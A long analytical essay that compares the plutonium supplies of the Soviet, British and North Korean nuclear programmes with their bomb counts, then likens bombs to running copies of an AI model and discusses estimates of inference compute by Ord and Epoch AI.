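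The target closely matches the plutonium figures. At 6.4 kg each, 153 bombs needed 979 kg. By Diakov's estimates, the reactors made 1,200 kg from 1950 to 1954, and about 990 kg would have remained after losses in separation and in shaping the metal. The match may be partly luck, because the planners could not know exactly how the new reactors would perform or how much uranium would go into the later bombs. But it suggests that they set the number of bombs by the material they expected to have.

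Artemov reports that the Soviet Union had about 150 bombs in 1954, almost exactly the number planned. The plan covered production over five years rather than the size of the stockpile, but the atomic industry must still have come close to its target.

### Reconciling the bomb counts

Analysts disagree on the size of the early Soviet stockpile. Norris and Kristensen give year-by-year totals of 1, 5, 25, 50, 120 and 150 bombs for 1949 to 1954. Another widely repeated count is 29 bombs of the RDS-1 type by the end of 1951. According to the encyclopedia entry *RDS 1*, the Soviet Union had completed a pilot series of five by March 1950 but did not start serial production until December 1951. If so, it built nearly all of the 29 before serial production began.

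The calculation below uses the stockpile equation as a check. It counts only plutonium that the reactors had made by the end of September each year, to allow for the time slugs spent in the reactor and the cooling pool. It then deducts 13 percent for losses in separation and another 5 percent for losses in shaping the metal, a rate that Diakov takes from American experience. It also deducts 6.4 kg for the first test and 4 kg for each later one.

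| End of year | Plutonium available for bombs | Bomb-equivalents at 6.4 kg | Norris and Kristensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 19 kg | 3 | 1 |
| 1950 | 66 kg | 10 | 5 |
| 1951 | 202 kg | 32 | 25 |
| 1952 | 436 kg | 68 | 50 |
| 1953 | 677 kg | 106 | 120 |
| 1954 | 886 kg | 138 | 150 |

A count of 29 bombs at the end of 1951 is close to the ceiling of 32. Given the uncertainty about losses and delays, the Soviet Union seems to have turned nearly all its plutonium into bombs as it became available. Norris and Kristensen's figure of 25 for that year is a round number and does not seriously conflict with 29.

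The pilot series of five bombs, completed in March 1950, is harder to explain because the Soviet Union could have had plutonium for only about four by then, not counting the one it had tested. The five may include the test device, or the last bomb may have received its core later. Norris and Kristensen's figure of five for the end of 1950 is probably too low. It matches the pilot series, but by December there was enough plutonium for about ten.

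The 1952 and 1953 figures in the stockpile series imply that the Soviet Union added 70 bombs in a single year. The plutonium that became available in 1953 would have been enough for only about 38 bombs of the first type. Composite cores, smaller plutonium cores and plutonium left over from 1952 could explain part of the difference. The series may also place some bombs in the wrong year. It may itself rest partly on estimates of Soviet plutonium, so its rough agreement with the calculation is not independent proof.

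An older estimate of the plutonium, by Cochran and Norris, is based on the radioactivity in the Techa River. A reactor makes about 3.3 curies of strontium-90 and 3.6 curies of caesium-137 for each gram of plutonium. The operators had released about 300,000 curies of each by the end of 1951, which implies that they had recovered roughly 100 kg of plutonium. That would have been enough for only about 15 bombs of the RDS-1 type, so either the estimate or the count of 29 must be wrong. The estimate assumes that all the waste went into the river, so it would be too low if the plant had kept some back. Diakov's figures imply more than twice as much plutonium, and they are more convincing because they draw on government reports from the time.

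The evidence points to plutonium as the main limit on Soviet stockpile growth until at least the end of 1951. In the United States in 1947, however, other bomb parts had been scarcer than plutonium. The Soviet government knew which parts an atomic bomb needed and gave the programme absolute priority, so it had less reason to leave plutonium unused. From 1953 the limit is less clear, because the new designs used less plutonium and the diffusion plants supplied more highly enriched uranium.

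A state that starts later can catch up in yearly fissile material output long before it catches up in bombs. In 1951 Soviet reactors made 211 kg of plutonium, a little under half of Hanford's estimated capacity of 460 kg, but the United States had about 15 times as many bombs. It had been accumulating plutonium since 1944 and had several tonnes of HEU to combine with it.

### Storage, aircraft and range

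The Soviet air force could not have used the first bombs at short notice. The First Main Directorate, the agency that ran the atomic industry, controlled them and, according to Artemov, also commanded the military units that accepted the bombs, stored them and prepared them for use. It kept the first bombs in parts at KB-11, the design bureau at Sarov, nearly 400 km east of Moscow. In a war, crews would have had to move the parts to an airfield and assemble them there. The air force seems to have received its first atomic bombs only in 1954, and the military branch responsible for them was not complete until the late 1950s.

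The Americans also kept their bombs in civilian storage in the late 1940s, but the Strategic Air Command had practised for years with modified aircraft. No Soviet aircraft dropped a live atomic bomb until October 1951.

RDS-1 weighed 4.7 tonnes and was 3.3 metres long and 1.5 metres across, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. The Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, was the only Soviet bomber that could carry it far. Soviet engineers had worked from three B-29s that landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japan. With a bomb on board, a Tu-4 could fly about 5,000 km, so it could attack targets up to about 2,500 km away and return.

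The Tu-4 could reach London, Paris and the American bomber bases in Britain, but it could not fly to the United States and back. From the far east of Siberia it could have reached Seattle, about 4,000 km away, on a one-way flight. New York, about 6,500 km from Murmansk, was too far even for that. The crews would also have had to find their targets and get past American fighters in a slow, propeller-driven aircraft.

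The early Soviet arsenal was therefore most useful in Europe. Under Offtackle, the American war plan of December 1949, most of the first strike would have come from eight British bases. A Soviet attack on those bases would have needed only a handful of bombs, far fewer than an attack on American industry. Ten bombs in late 1950 could have badly disrupted the American offensive if the Tu-4s had got through in time. But the bombers might have had to wait for their bombs to arrive from Sarov, and American planners intended to strike on the sixth day of the war.

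More types of aircraft could carry lighter bombs. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that RDS-4 weighed 1.2 tonnes, about a quarter as much as RDS-1, and yielded 28 kilotons in an air-dropped test on 23 August 1953. It became the first Soviet tactical nuclear weapon, meant for use near the battlefield rather than against distant cities. By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had jet bombers, and its first aircraft able to attack the United States and return were entering service.

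### How American intelligence estimated the arsenal

American analysts of the late 1940s had no photographs of the Soviet plants and almost no informants inside them, so they began with the supply of uranium. The American and British governments had bought as much rich ore as they could find, and Groves believed that the Soviet Union would have to use poor ore for many years. Analysts watched the mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany that supplied the Soviet programme, and followed deliveries of calcium, which a plant needs to turn uranium compounds into metal.

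The Soviet Union was short of ore. The August 1945 decree that set up the programme's governing committee required it to use deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries (reprinted in part in Zavalishin, 2007, *Создание промышленности ядерных боеприпасов*, "The Creation of the Nuclear Munitions Industry"). According to Artemov, Soviet leaders accused the Ministry of Geology in April 1949 of failing to find rich and easily accessible uranium. But the shortage delayed the first bomb less than the Americans expected, because one 100-megawatt reactor needed only 120 to 130 tonnes of uranium to start.

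Even perfect information about ore would have given analysts only a rough estimate of the number of Soviet bombs. Overall, the American programme used about 10 tonnes of uranium to produce the plutonium for one Nagasaki-type bomb. Diakov estimates that reactor A discharged about 340 tonnes of uranium a year in the early 1950s for 58 kg of plutonium, or about 38 tonnes of uranium per bomb. Its operators removed the slugs much earlier, so each tonne contained less plutonium. Analysts who knew the exact Soviet uranium supply could therefore have been wrong about the number of bombs by a factor of almost four. They also had to guess how many reactors there were, when the reactors had started and how often they broke down.

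In July 1949 the American agencies thought that the Soviet Union could test a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably do so by mid-1953. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) repeated these dates in a memorandum of 20 September, three weeks after the test. American aircraft had by then collected radioactive debris, but the news had not reached the office that wrote the memorandum. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

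The test showed that the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a bomb by August 1949. From that date, analysts could infer roughly when its first reactor had started and how large it was, then project later output from assumptions about ore and new reactors. In early 1950 the CIA and other agencies forecast a stockpile of 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, rising to 200 by mid-1954.

### NSC-68 and the danger date of 1954

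That forecast appears in NSC-68, a strategy paper completed in April 1950 by State and Defense Department officials led by Paul Nitze. Truman had asked for a review of American strategy in January, when he decided to go ahead with thermonuclear weapons. NSC-68 called for a rapid build-up of American and allied forces and identified 1954, nearly five years after the first Soviet test, as the year of greatest danger.

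NSC 68 assumed that 40 to 60 percent of the bombs the Soviet Union sent would reach their targets. A force of 200 bombs could therefore deliver about 100, which NSC 68 judged would seriously damage the United States. With that many bombs, Soviet leaders might think that a surprise attack could cancel out the American advantage. A handful of bombs in 1950 could not do that, despite the political shock of the test.

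The comparison below uses mid-year figures. For the two estimates of the outcome, each mid-year figure is the average of the year-end figures before and after it. This assumes that the Norris and Kristensen series, like the other, gives year-end counts.

| Middle of year | Forecast in NSC-68 | Bomb-equivalents from plutonium | Norris and Kristensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 7 | 3 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 21 | 15 |
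| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 | 38 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 87 | 85 |
| 1954 | 200 | 122 | 135 |

The forecast was too high for 1950 and 1951, probably in part because analysts did not know about the breakdowns at reactor A. It was reasonable for 1952 and 1953, when both estimates of the outcome were within or near its range. For 1954 it was too high by about half. The Soviet Union could have had 200 plutonium bombs by then only if the average bomb used about 40 percent less plutonium than RDS-1. The newest designs could use that little, but older bombs were still a large part of the stockpile.

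NSC-68 acknowledged that the forecast covered only "known or deducible" Soviet facilities. It warned that unknown plants could make the true number higher and that operating problems could make it lower. An early date also helped its case for much higher military spending, which Truman had been holding down. However, the intelligence agencies had supplied the numbers, and for most years the errors were modest given how little anyone knew.

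In August 1951 a follow-up paper, NSC-114, made the forecast less accurate by moving the expected date of a Soviet stockpile of 200 weapons from mid-1954 to mid-1953. The actual number in mid-1953 was probably between 80 and 90. By then the Korean War had shown that a communist state was willing to attack across a border, and the United States was rapidly expanding its own production of fissile material.

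The larger error was about delivery. NSC-68 stated that the Soviet Union already had more than enough bombers for its bombs, which was true in terms of the number of aircraft. Soviet factories built about 850 Tu-4s, fewer than the 1,200 that American planners had expected by July 1952 but many times the number of atomic bombs. But in 1954 the air force was only beginning to receive atomic bombs, and its Tu-4s could not fly to the United States and back. Even with 200 bombs, the Soviet Union could not have delivered 100 to American cities that year, except perhaps by sending crews on one-way flights to the few cities within reach.

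## Britain after 1952 and North Korea after 2006

Britain exploded its first atomic device off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, and North Korea tested its first on 9 October 2006. Both had much smaller reactors than the United States, so a shortage of fissile material should be easiest to see there. North Korea fits this expectation, since its reactor could make plutonium for only about one bomb a year. Britain fits it poorly, because for most of the 1950s it had plutonium for about three times as many bombs as the usual counts of its stockpile show.

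### British plutonium and bombs, 1952 to 1962

Britain's first plutonium came from two reactors at Windscale (now Sellafield) in north-west England. *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), gives their initial power as 76 and 104 megawatts, rising to about 110 and 140 after 1953. At IPFM's rate of 0.92 grams per megawatt-day, they could make about 60 kg of plutonium a year at first and 84 kg later, enough for 10 to 14 Nagasaki-type bombs a year. From 1954 they also made tritium, which reduced their plutonium output.

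The plutonium went to Aldermaston, the weapons establishment west of London that made the cores. The Ministry of Defence published the yearly delivery figures in *Plutonium and Aldermaston* (2000). The totals below subtract the residues that Aldermaston sent back to Sellafield for recovery. The bomb-equivalents also allow 4.4 kg for each test, IPFM's average for all 45 British tests. The last column comes from the stockpile series by Norris and Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP reprints in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

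| Year to 31 March | Plutonium delivered | Net total to date | Bomb-equivalents at 6.2 kg, after tests | Bombs at the end of the previous December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 20 kg | 20 kg | 3 | none |
| 1954 | 90 kg | 104 kg | 15 | 1 |
| 1956 | 75 kg | 238 kg | 36 | 10 |
| 1958 | 115 kg | 413 kg | 55 | 20 |
| 1960 | 150 kg | 681 kg | 95 | 25 |
| 1961 | 272 kg | 935 kg | 136 | 30 |
| 1962 | 436 kg | 1,332 kg | 199 | 50 |
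| 1963 | 486 kg | 1,581 kg | 239 | 205 |

The ministry has less confidence in its records from before the mid-1960s, but it considers Sellafield's delivery accounts good for all periods. Those accounts also fit an independent estimate by IPFM, which calculated from reactor power that Windscale made about 350 kg of plutonium before it closed in 1957. Newer reactors could have supplied the other 60 kg or so that Aldermaston had received by March 1958. The figures for 1961 to 1963 are upper limits, because Britain began sending plutonium to the United States in 1960 and some of it passed through Aldermaston.

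Britain was short of plutonium at the time of its first test. A core the size of the Nagasaki bomb's would have used nearly a third of the plutonium delivered in the year to March 1953. The shortage eased within 18 months. The Royal Air Force received its first atomic bombs, called Blue Danube, on 7 and 11 November 1953, and by March 1954 Aldermaston had enough plutonium for about 15 bombs.

### Why Britain built so few bombs in the 1950s

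The gap between plutonium and bombs in the mid-1950s is unlikely to be the result of bomb counts that are too low. Britain had ten bombs on hand in 1955 and 14 in 1956, almost exactly the numbers Norris and Kristensen give.

The counts for the following years are less certain. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, reports that Britain had made only about 20 Blue Danubes when production ended in early 1958, which supports the series. Other accounts give a total of 58, close to the 55 bombs that the plutonium would have allowed. If that total is correct, Britain had by then used nearly all its plutonium.

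Official disclosures also show that the older series is too low for the 1970s. Kristensen (2011), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, concluded from them that Britain had more than 500 warheads in that decade, while the older series never exceeds 350. Freedman (2021), in *The UK Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*, puts the number at over 400. He adds that outsiders usually exaggerated the British stockpile before the late 1990s, but the older series gives too few warheads for the 1970s. The counts for 1957 to 1961 could therefore be too low as well, but the shortfall of 1955 and 1956 still needs an explanation.

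One cause was the way Britain made the bombs. *First Waltz*, a history of Blue Danube, describes the first ones as hand-crafted prototypes, which the air force received for both training and active service. Britain deployed the bomb before testing its components. More plutonium alone would not have enabled a workshop building prototypes by hand to produce a dozen a year.

Britain also had little use for more bombs at first, because the air force had no aircraft that could carry a Blue Danube until February 1955, when it received its first Valiant, the earliest of the three types of jet known as V-bombers. Bombers soon outnumbered bombs. In 1955 Harold Macmillan, then Minister of Defence, expected to have 240 V-bombers during 1958, each with one bomb. The plutonium on hand that March would have armed fewer than a quarter of them, and the bombs in the usual count fewer than a tenth. Fissile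 material was therefore too scarce for the force Britain wanted, as it had been for American planners in 1945, but this scarcity does not explain why the stockpile was as small as 20.

A third reason was that better weapons were coming. Britain carried out 18 tests between 1956 and 1958, many of them to develop a thermonuclear bomb, and officials had good reason to save plutonium for the new designs. American officials had faced the same choice in 1946, when composite cores were in development.

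Britain made up for its shortage of bombs with American ones. Under an arrangement called Project E, American weapons armed V-bombers at three British bases from 1958, and American warheads armed 60 Thor missiles from 1959 to 1963. American personnel kept custody of the bombs. The bombers could do far more damage than the British stockpile alone would suggest, but half the force could not use its weapons unless the US president released them.

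### The jump to about 200 bombs

The count rose from 50 in 1961 to 205 in 1962. New reactors made a number that high possible. Four at Calder Hall, next to Windscale, started up from 1956, and four at Chapelcross in Scotland followed by early 1960. They also generated electricity, but their operators ran them mainly for plutonium until 1964. According to IPFM, each ran at 180 to 240 megawatts, so at full power all eight could make about 480 to 650 kg of plutonium a year, six to eight times as much as the Windscale pair.

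In October 1957 one of the two Windscale reactors caught fire while operators were annealing its graphite, a treatment that had helped to save the Hanford reactors. Both Windscale reactors closed permanently. Plutonium deliveries to Aldermaston still rose by a third the following year because Calder Hall was already running.

New output alone cannot explain the jump. At 4 to 5 kg each, 155 extra bombs would need 620 to 775 kg of plutonium, more than Aldermaston received in any one year before 1965. If the 1961 count is right, Britain had several hundred kilograms left over from earlier years, and the jump came largely from turning that stock into bombs, much as the United States had done in 1948. If the count is too low, the growth was more gradual than the series shows. Aldermaston's accounts do suggest a burst of manufacturing, because they show that it returned 237 kg of plutonium residues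 to Sellafield in the year to March 1963, six times as much as the year before.

The supply of HEU had also grown. The gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst, near Liverpool, made HEU from 1954 to 1962, and IPFM assumes that its capacity more than tripled between 1956 and 1959. Britain has never published the plant's output. IPFM estimates 9 to 13 tonnes, while earlier independent estimates were 4 to 5 tonnes. The higher range fits Britain's declared total of 26.4 tonnes of HEU acquired, at least 14 tonnes of which seem to have come from the United States. Even 4 tonnes would have been enough for more than 250 implosion bombs at 15 kg each, so HEU probably did not limit the stockpile in 1962.

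Britain's exchanges of material with the United States mostly came too late to contribute to the jump in its stockpile. Under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, Britain sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium between 1960 and 1979 and received 7.5 tonnes of HEU and 6.7 kg of tritium. Only half a tonne of that plutonium was sent in the first exchange, from 1960 to 1969. Another 4.1 tonnes went after 1964. The prospect of American HEU may have made it easier to end production at Capenhurst, but few of the bombs Britain had in 1962 can have depended on American HEU.

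American design information had a quicker effect. The 1958 agreement allowed Britain to build its own version of an American thermonuclear warhead, which it put into a bomb called Yellow Sun Mk 2. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the bomb entered service in 1961 and no more than 150 were built. Red Beard, a smaller fission bomb, arrived at about the same time, and the air force opened stores for 32 in Cyprus and 48 in Singapore. Together the two types could account for the whole increase. By 1962 Britain had enough megaton weapons of its own for the V-bombers to give up their American ones.

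### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea had one working production reactor in 2006, at Yongbyon. It releases 20 to 25 megawatts of heat, a tenth or less of the design power of each wartime Hanford reactor. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would make 6.6 to 8.2 kg a year if it ran continuously.

The reactor had been running since 1986, with a break from 1994 to 2003 under an agreement with the United States. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos who visited North Korea a few weeks after the test, estimated that the country had separated 40 to 50 kg of plutonium. The reactor would produce that much in about six years of uninterrupted operation, and it would have been enough for six to eight Nagasaki-type bombs.

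A core of that type would have used 12 to 16 percent of the stock. North Korea later told the United States that it had used only about 2 kg, or roughly 5 percent. The explosion was very weak, at less than a kiloton, which fits either a small core or a larger one that failed. Either way, the test used a much smaller share of the stock than the first Soviet test had.

North Korea has carried out five more tests, in 2009, 2013, 2016 (two) and 2017. If each of the six tests used 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, together they consumed 24 to 30 kg, roughly a quarter of what the country has ever separated. The total may be lower, because some of the later devices may have used highly enriched uranium.

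The plutonium stock has grown slowly since. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from the American research organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), estimates it at 66 to 81 kg. That is at most 41 kg more than Hecker's estimate nearly 20 years earlier, or about 2 kg a year after subtracting the plutonium used in tests. The reactor stood idle from 2007 to 2013 and has often stopped since then. At 4 to 5 kg per bomb, the plutonium alone would be enough for 13 to 20 bombs.

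### How enrichment changed the rate

In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. He saw 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, groups of machines that pass the gas from one to the next. His hosts said the plant could produce 8,000 separative work units a year and was for making reactor fuel. If it made weapons-grade HEU instead, at the 211 units per kilogram that applied to the Soviet plants, it could produce about 38 kg a year. That would be enough for two or three implosion bombs, compared with about one from the reactor.

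North Korea doubled the size of the enrichment plant's building in 2013. If capacity also doubled, and all of it was used for weapons, the plant had made about one tonne of HEU by the end of 2025, enough for 55 to 85 bombs at 12 to 18 kg each. A second plant, at Kangson near Pyongyang, would add to that. Enrichment has therefore probably supplied most of the material for North Korea's present arsenal.

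In September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, said that North Korea had built another enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). An annex at Kangson had also begun operating. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) adds that an extension to the first Yongbyon plant was under construction in mid-September and that its exterior was complete by late October.

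If the new building holds 28 cascades like those Hecker saw, its capacity is about 37,000 separative work units a year. It could then make about 177 kg of HEU a year, enough for 10 to 15 bombs. The estimate assumes that North Korea fills the building, uses centrifuges no better than those of 2010 and runs all of them for weapons. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has said that the North is already producing enough material for 10 to 20 weapons a year.

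The uncertainty is large because the IAEA has had no access to North Korean sites since 2009 and relies on satellite images and photographs from North Korean state media. Satellite images can show roofs, cooling units and traffic, but not how many centrifuges are spinning or how far they enrich the uranium. A reactor's output is easier to estimate from outside because the reactor has to release its heat.

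### Possible and assembled warheads in 2026

The most widely used estimate is from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. They think that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* cites outside experts who estimate about 50 assembled warheads and enough material for up to 90. These estimates are hardly independent, since Kristensen and Korda work at the Federation of American Scientists and their SIPRI figures summarise the ones they publish there.

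SIPRI estimated that North Korea had assembled up to 30 warheads in 2023 and up to 50 in 2024, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea estimated to possess up to 50 nuclear weapons*. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026) reports the latest rise, from 50 to 60 in a year. An average of ten a year is plausible given the size of the enrichment plants. But the yearly changes are a poor measure of production because analysts also revise their estimates of the existing stockpile. North Korea is unlikely to have built 20 warheads in one year and none in the next.

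Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* reports a much higher estimate from the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean state institute, which thinks the number could reach 400 by 2040, an increase of about 17 a year. North Korea has enough plutonium for around 20 bombs at most, so an arsenal of 150 would need about 1.6 tonnes of HEU, even at 12 kg per warhead. That would require Kangson to have been productive for years or the centrifuges to be much better than those of 2010. Neither is impossible, but the SIPRI figure needs fewer assumptions.

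The number of possible warheads exceeds the number assembled partly because some material is always in process, though at ten warheads a year a six-month delay would account for only about five. The rest of the gap depends on how analysts make the two estimates. When estimating possible warheads, they may assume too little material per bomb for the most powerful designs. NTI puts the yield of the 2017 test at 100 to 370 kilotons, and a thermonuclear warhead of that kind probably needs extra HEU for its second stage.

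To estimate assembled warheads, Kristensen and Korda also look at the missiles and other forces that could deliver them. North Korea has little reason to finish a warhead before it has a missile to carry it, and it may want a reserve of material for new designs or tests. Nobody outside the country has counted the warheads. The gap of 30 could therefore be a real stock of unused material or result from a wrong assumption about how much each warhead contains.

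Unlike Britain, North Korea has not settled for a small arsenal. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, has called for "exponential" growth. However, Jeon Gyeong-ju of the Korean institute thinks North Korea's arsenal outwardly looks like a force for limited nuclear war but still needs substantial improvements.

### How fast six states reached 10 and 100 bombs

The figures below use the official count for the United States and the Norris and Kristensen series for the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

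| State | First test | Years to about 10 bombs | Years to about 100 bombs | Main material in the early bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | 1 | 3–4 | plutonium, with HEU from 1948 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 1–2 | 4 | plutonium |
| Britain | October 1952 | 3 | 9–10 | plutonium, later with HEU |
| France | February 1960 | 5–6 | 13–14 | plutonium |
| China | October 1964 | 1–2 | 7 | HEU |
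| North Korea | October 2006 | 15 at most | not reached after 19 | plutonium, now mostly HEU |

North Korea's first figure is based on the estimate that it had assembled 10 to 20 warheads by 2021. Norris and Kristensen gave 10 as an upper limit in 2009, so North Korea may have reached 10 much sooner. If the South Korean estimate of 150 is right, it has also passed 100.

The British and Chinese figures are uncertain too. Britain had enough plutonium for 100 bombs by about mid-1960, so if the older series is too low, Britain may have reached that number a year or two earlier than the series shows. The Chinese figures are probably too high. Norris and Kristensen cut their count from 400 to 200 in 2006 because of new information. If their earlier figures were also double the true number, China reached 100 bombs in 1977, 13 years after its first test.

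Stockpiles sometimes grew slowly for reasons other than a shortage of fissile material. China reached ten bombs quickly with HEU, although its first production reactor did not start up until two years after its first test. France was slower partly because it had no bomber to carry its weapons until 1964. North Korea is the clearest case of a state held back by a shortage of material, at least until its centrifuges had been running for some years.

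Britain's later arsenal was small by choice. According to Freedman, governments of both parties have aimed to keep the fewest weapons that would still deter an attack. In practice this has meant keeping one missile submarine at sea at all times. In March 1999 the country held 3.5 tonnes of plutonium in its weapons programme, enough for 700 to 880 bombs at 4 to 5 kg each, but it had only 185 warheads according to the series. France's count fell from 540 in 1992 to about 290 today. This was also a choice, since a state keeps the plutonium from the warheads it retires.

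For a long time, China also built fewer warheads than it could have. Kristensen and Korda note that it could have put several warheads on one missile from the early 1980s but did not until 2014. Its estimated 14 tonnes of HEU would be enough for about 700 warheads at 20 kg each, a figure that IPFM uses for Russian weapons. China had about 240 warheads in 2009 and about 620 by January 2026, so further growth may soon require new production or warheads that use less uranium.

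## Having an AI model and having the chips to run it

A company that has trained an AI model is like a state that has tested a bomb. It knows the model works, but how much work the model can do depends on how many chips the company has to run it. The trained model is a file of numbers, called the model weights, which a computer can copy like any other file. Engineers call running a trained model "inference" and the chip capacity used for it "inference compute".

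The terms of the stockpile equation have these counterparts:

| Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|
| A proven bomb design | Model weights |
| Output of fissile material | Inference compute |
| Material per bomb (m) | Computing per task |
| Bombs | Copies of the model running at once |

A copy here means one stream of work, not a duplicate of the model file. One running instance of a model can handle many streams at once, so it counts as many copies. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, but each running instance needs only a few dozen.

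The full comparison combines arguments that different authors made separately. Sastry, Heim and colleagues compared computing power with uranium in 2024, but they likened enrichment to training a model, not running it. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that chips limit the number of copies of a model that can run, without relying on a comparison with bombs. Later that year Epoch AI estimated how many human workers one company's chips could match.

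### Computing power and uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) examines how governments could regulate AI by controlling chips. An appendix compares the supply chains for enriched uranium and AI models. Mines supply uranium that plants then enrich, while factories turn raw materials into chips that developers use to train a model, whose abilities may or may not exceed some level of concern. Both processes are slow and expensive, and governments could monitor both.

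The comparison was meant to show that chip controls could work. Governments have tracked uranium for decades with inspections, export controls and serial numbers, and the appendix suggests similar methods for chips. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, restricts some goods because they have both civilian and military uses, and each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

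Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits of the comparison. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge rather than to the uranium inside it. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium. Chips are also harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

The most serious limit of the parallel is that anyone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip training, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Knowing how a bomb works, by contrast, has often not been enough to build one. In this version of the parallel, a shortage of chips prevents a model from being made. Once the weights exist, the number of chips determines how many copies can run, which is the question Ord took up a year later.

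### Ord's argument about computing per task

Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on hard problems when it has more computing power for each one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord set out what would follow if most progress came from giving models more computing power per problem.

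His argument starts with the chips that train a model, which the company can use to run it once training ends. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. Suppose a new model gets its abilities from using 100 times more computing per task rather than from a larger training run. The same chips can then run only 1 percent as many copies, so when the model is first ready, it can do only 1 percent as many tasks. In the stockpile equation, m has risen a hundredfold while P has stayed the same.

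The first AI system to match human workers might therefore cost more than those workers do. Ord thought this could give researchers time to study such a system, and governments time to see it demonstrated, before it transformed society. Stolen weights would also be worth less, because running the model on a large scale would cost a thief much more than the theft had saved in training. The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

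At the end of 1949, the Soviet Union was in a similar position to Ord's thief, because it knew the parameters of the American bombs but had only enough plutonium for about three bombs.

The figure of 1 percent probably overstates the loss. Ord offers a rule of thumb in which a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute, so 100 times more inference matches a training run about 25 times larger. But larger training runs usually produce larger models, which also need more computing to run. If the model and its training text each grew fivefold, each token (roughly three quarters of a word) would take about five times as much computing, and the company could run a fifth as many copies as before. With the inference method it could run a hundredth as many, or 5 percent of the number it could run after the larger training run.

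*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord 2025), which the research organisation GovAI published in a revised version in October, was more cautious about stolen weights, concluding that heavier use of inference would only "somewhat" reduce their value. It made an exception for people seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who need very good answers to a few questions rather than thousands of copies of a model. If extra computing can raise a model's performance, more models become good enough for that purpose.

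Ord also notes that the company could run the same number of copies more slowly instead of fewer copies. Either way, the total work done each day falls by the same factor. This would be a severe loss for a business with millions of customers, but a small group with one instance and one question might not much mind waiting about four days for a task that used to take an hour.

### How many workers OpenAI's chips could match

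In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks that GPT-5 could do. It based the estimate on how much text the chips could produce in a day and how much text corresponds to a day of human work.

Epoch estimated OpenAI's total capacity at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 processor. About 44 percent of that, or 480,000, was running models for users. Chips reach only a low share of their theoretical speed in practice, so this capacity could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so that would be enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

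Usage figures led to a similar estimate. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens, and business customers who connect their own software to the model would bring the total to about 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch then converted tokens into workdays in two ways:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by this number gives about 80 million workers.
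- In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight such hours take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Combining these produced a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The ranges behind the calculation show where most of the uncertainty comes from:

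| Assumption | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total chips | 0.8–1.4 million | 1.75 |
| Share of theoretical chip speed reached | 5–30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100–600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per human workday | 240,000–8 million | 33 |

The number of tokens in a workday affects the answer most. The usage figures also narrow the uncertainty about chip speed and operations per token, but not about how many tokens replace a day of human work. In nuclear terms, Epoch knew P fairly well and m very poorly. Estimates of the plutonium in an early implosion bomb vary much less, from about 4 to 6 kg.

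An older method divides a company's computing power by that of the human brain, without using tokens. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips had the computing power of only about 100,000 human brains. Epoch describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but that is only 70 times larger than 100,000. Nobody knows the brain's computing power well enough for this method to give a conclusive answer.

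Later data give a higher chip count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, split about evenly between research and inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), this estimate converts OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on rented computing gives 1.64 million.

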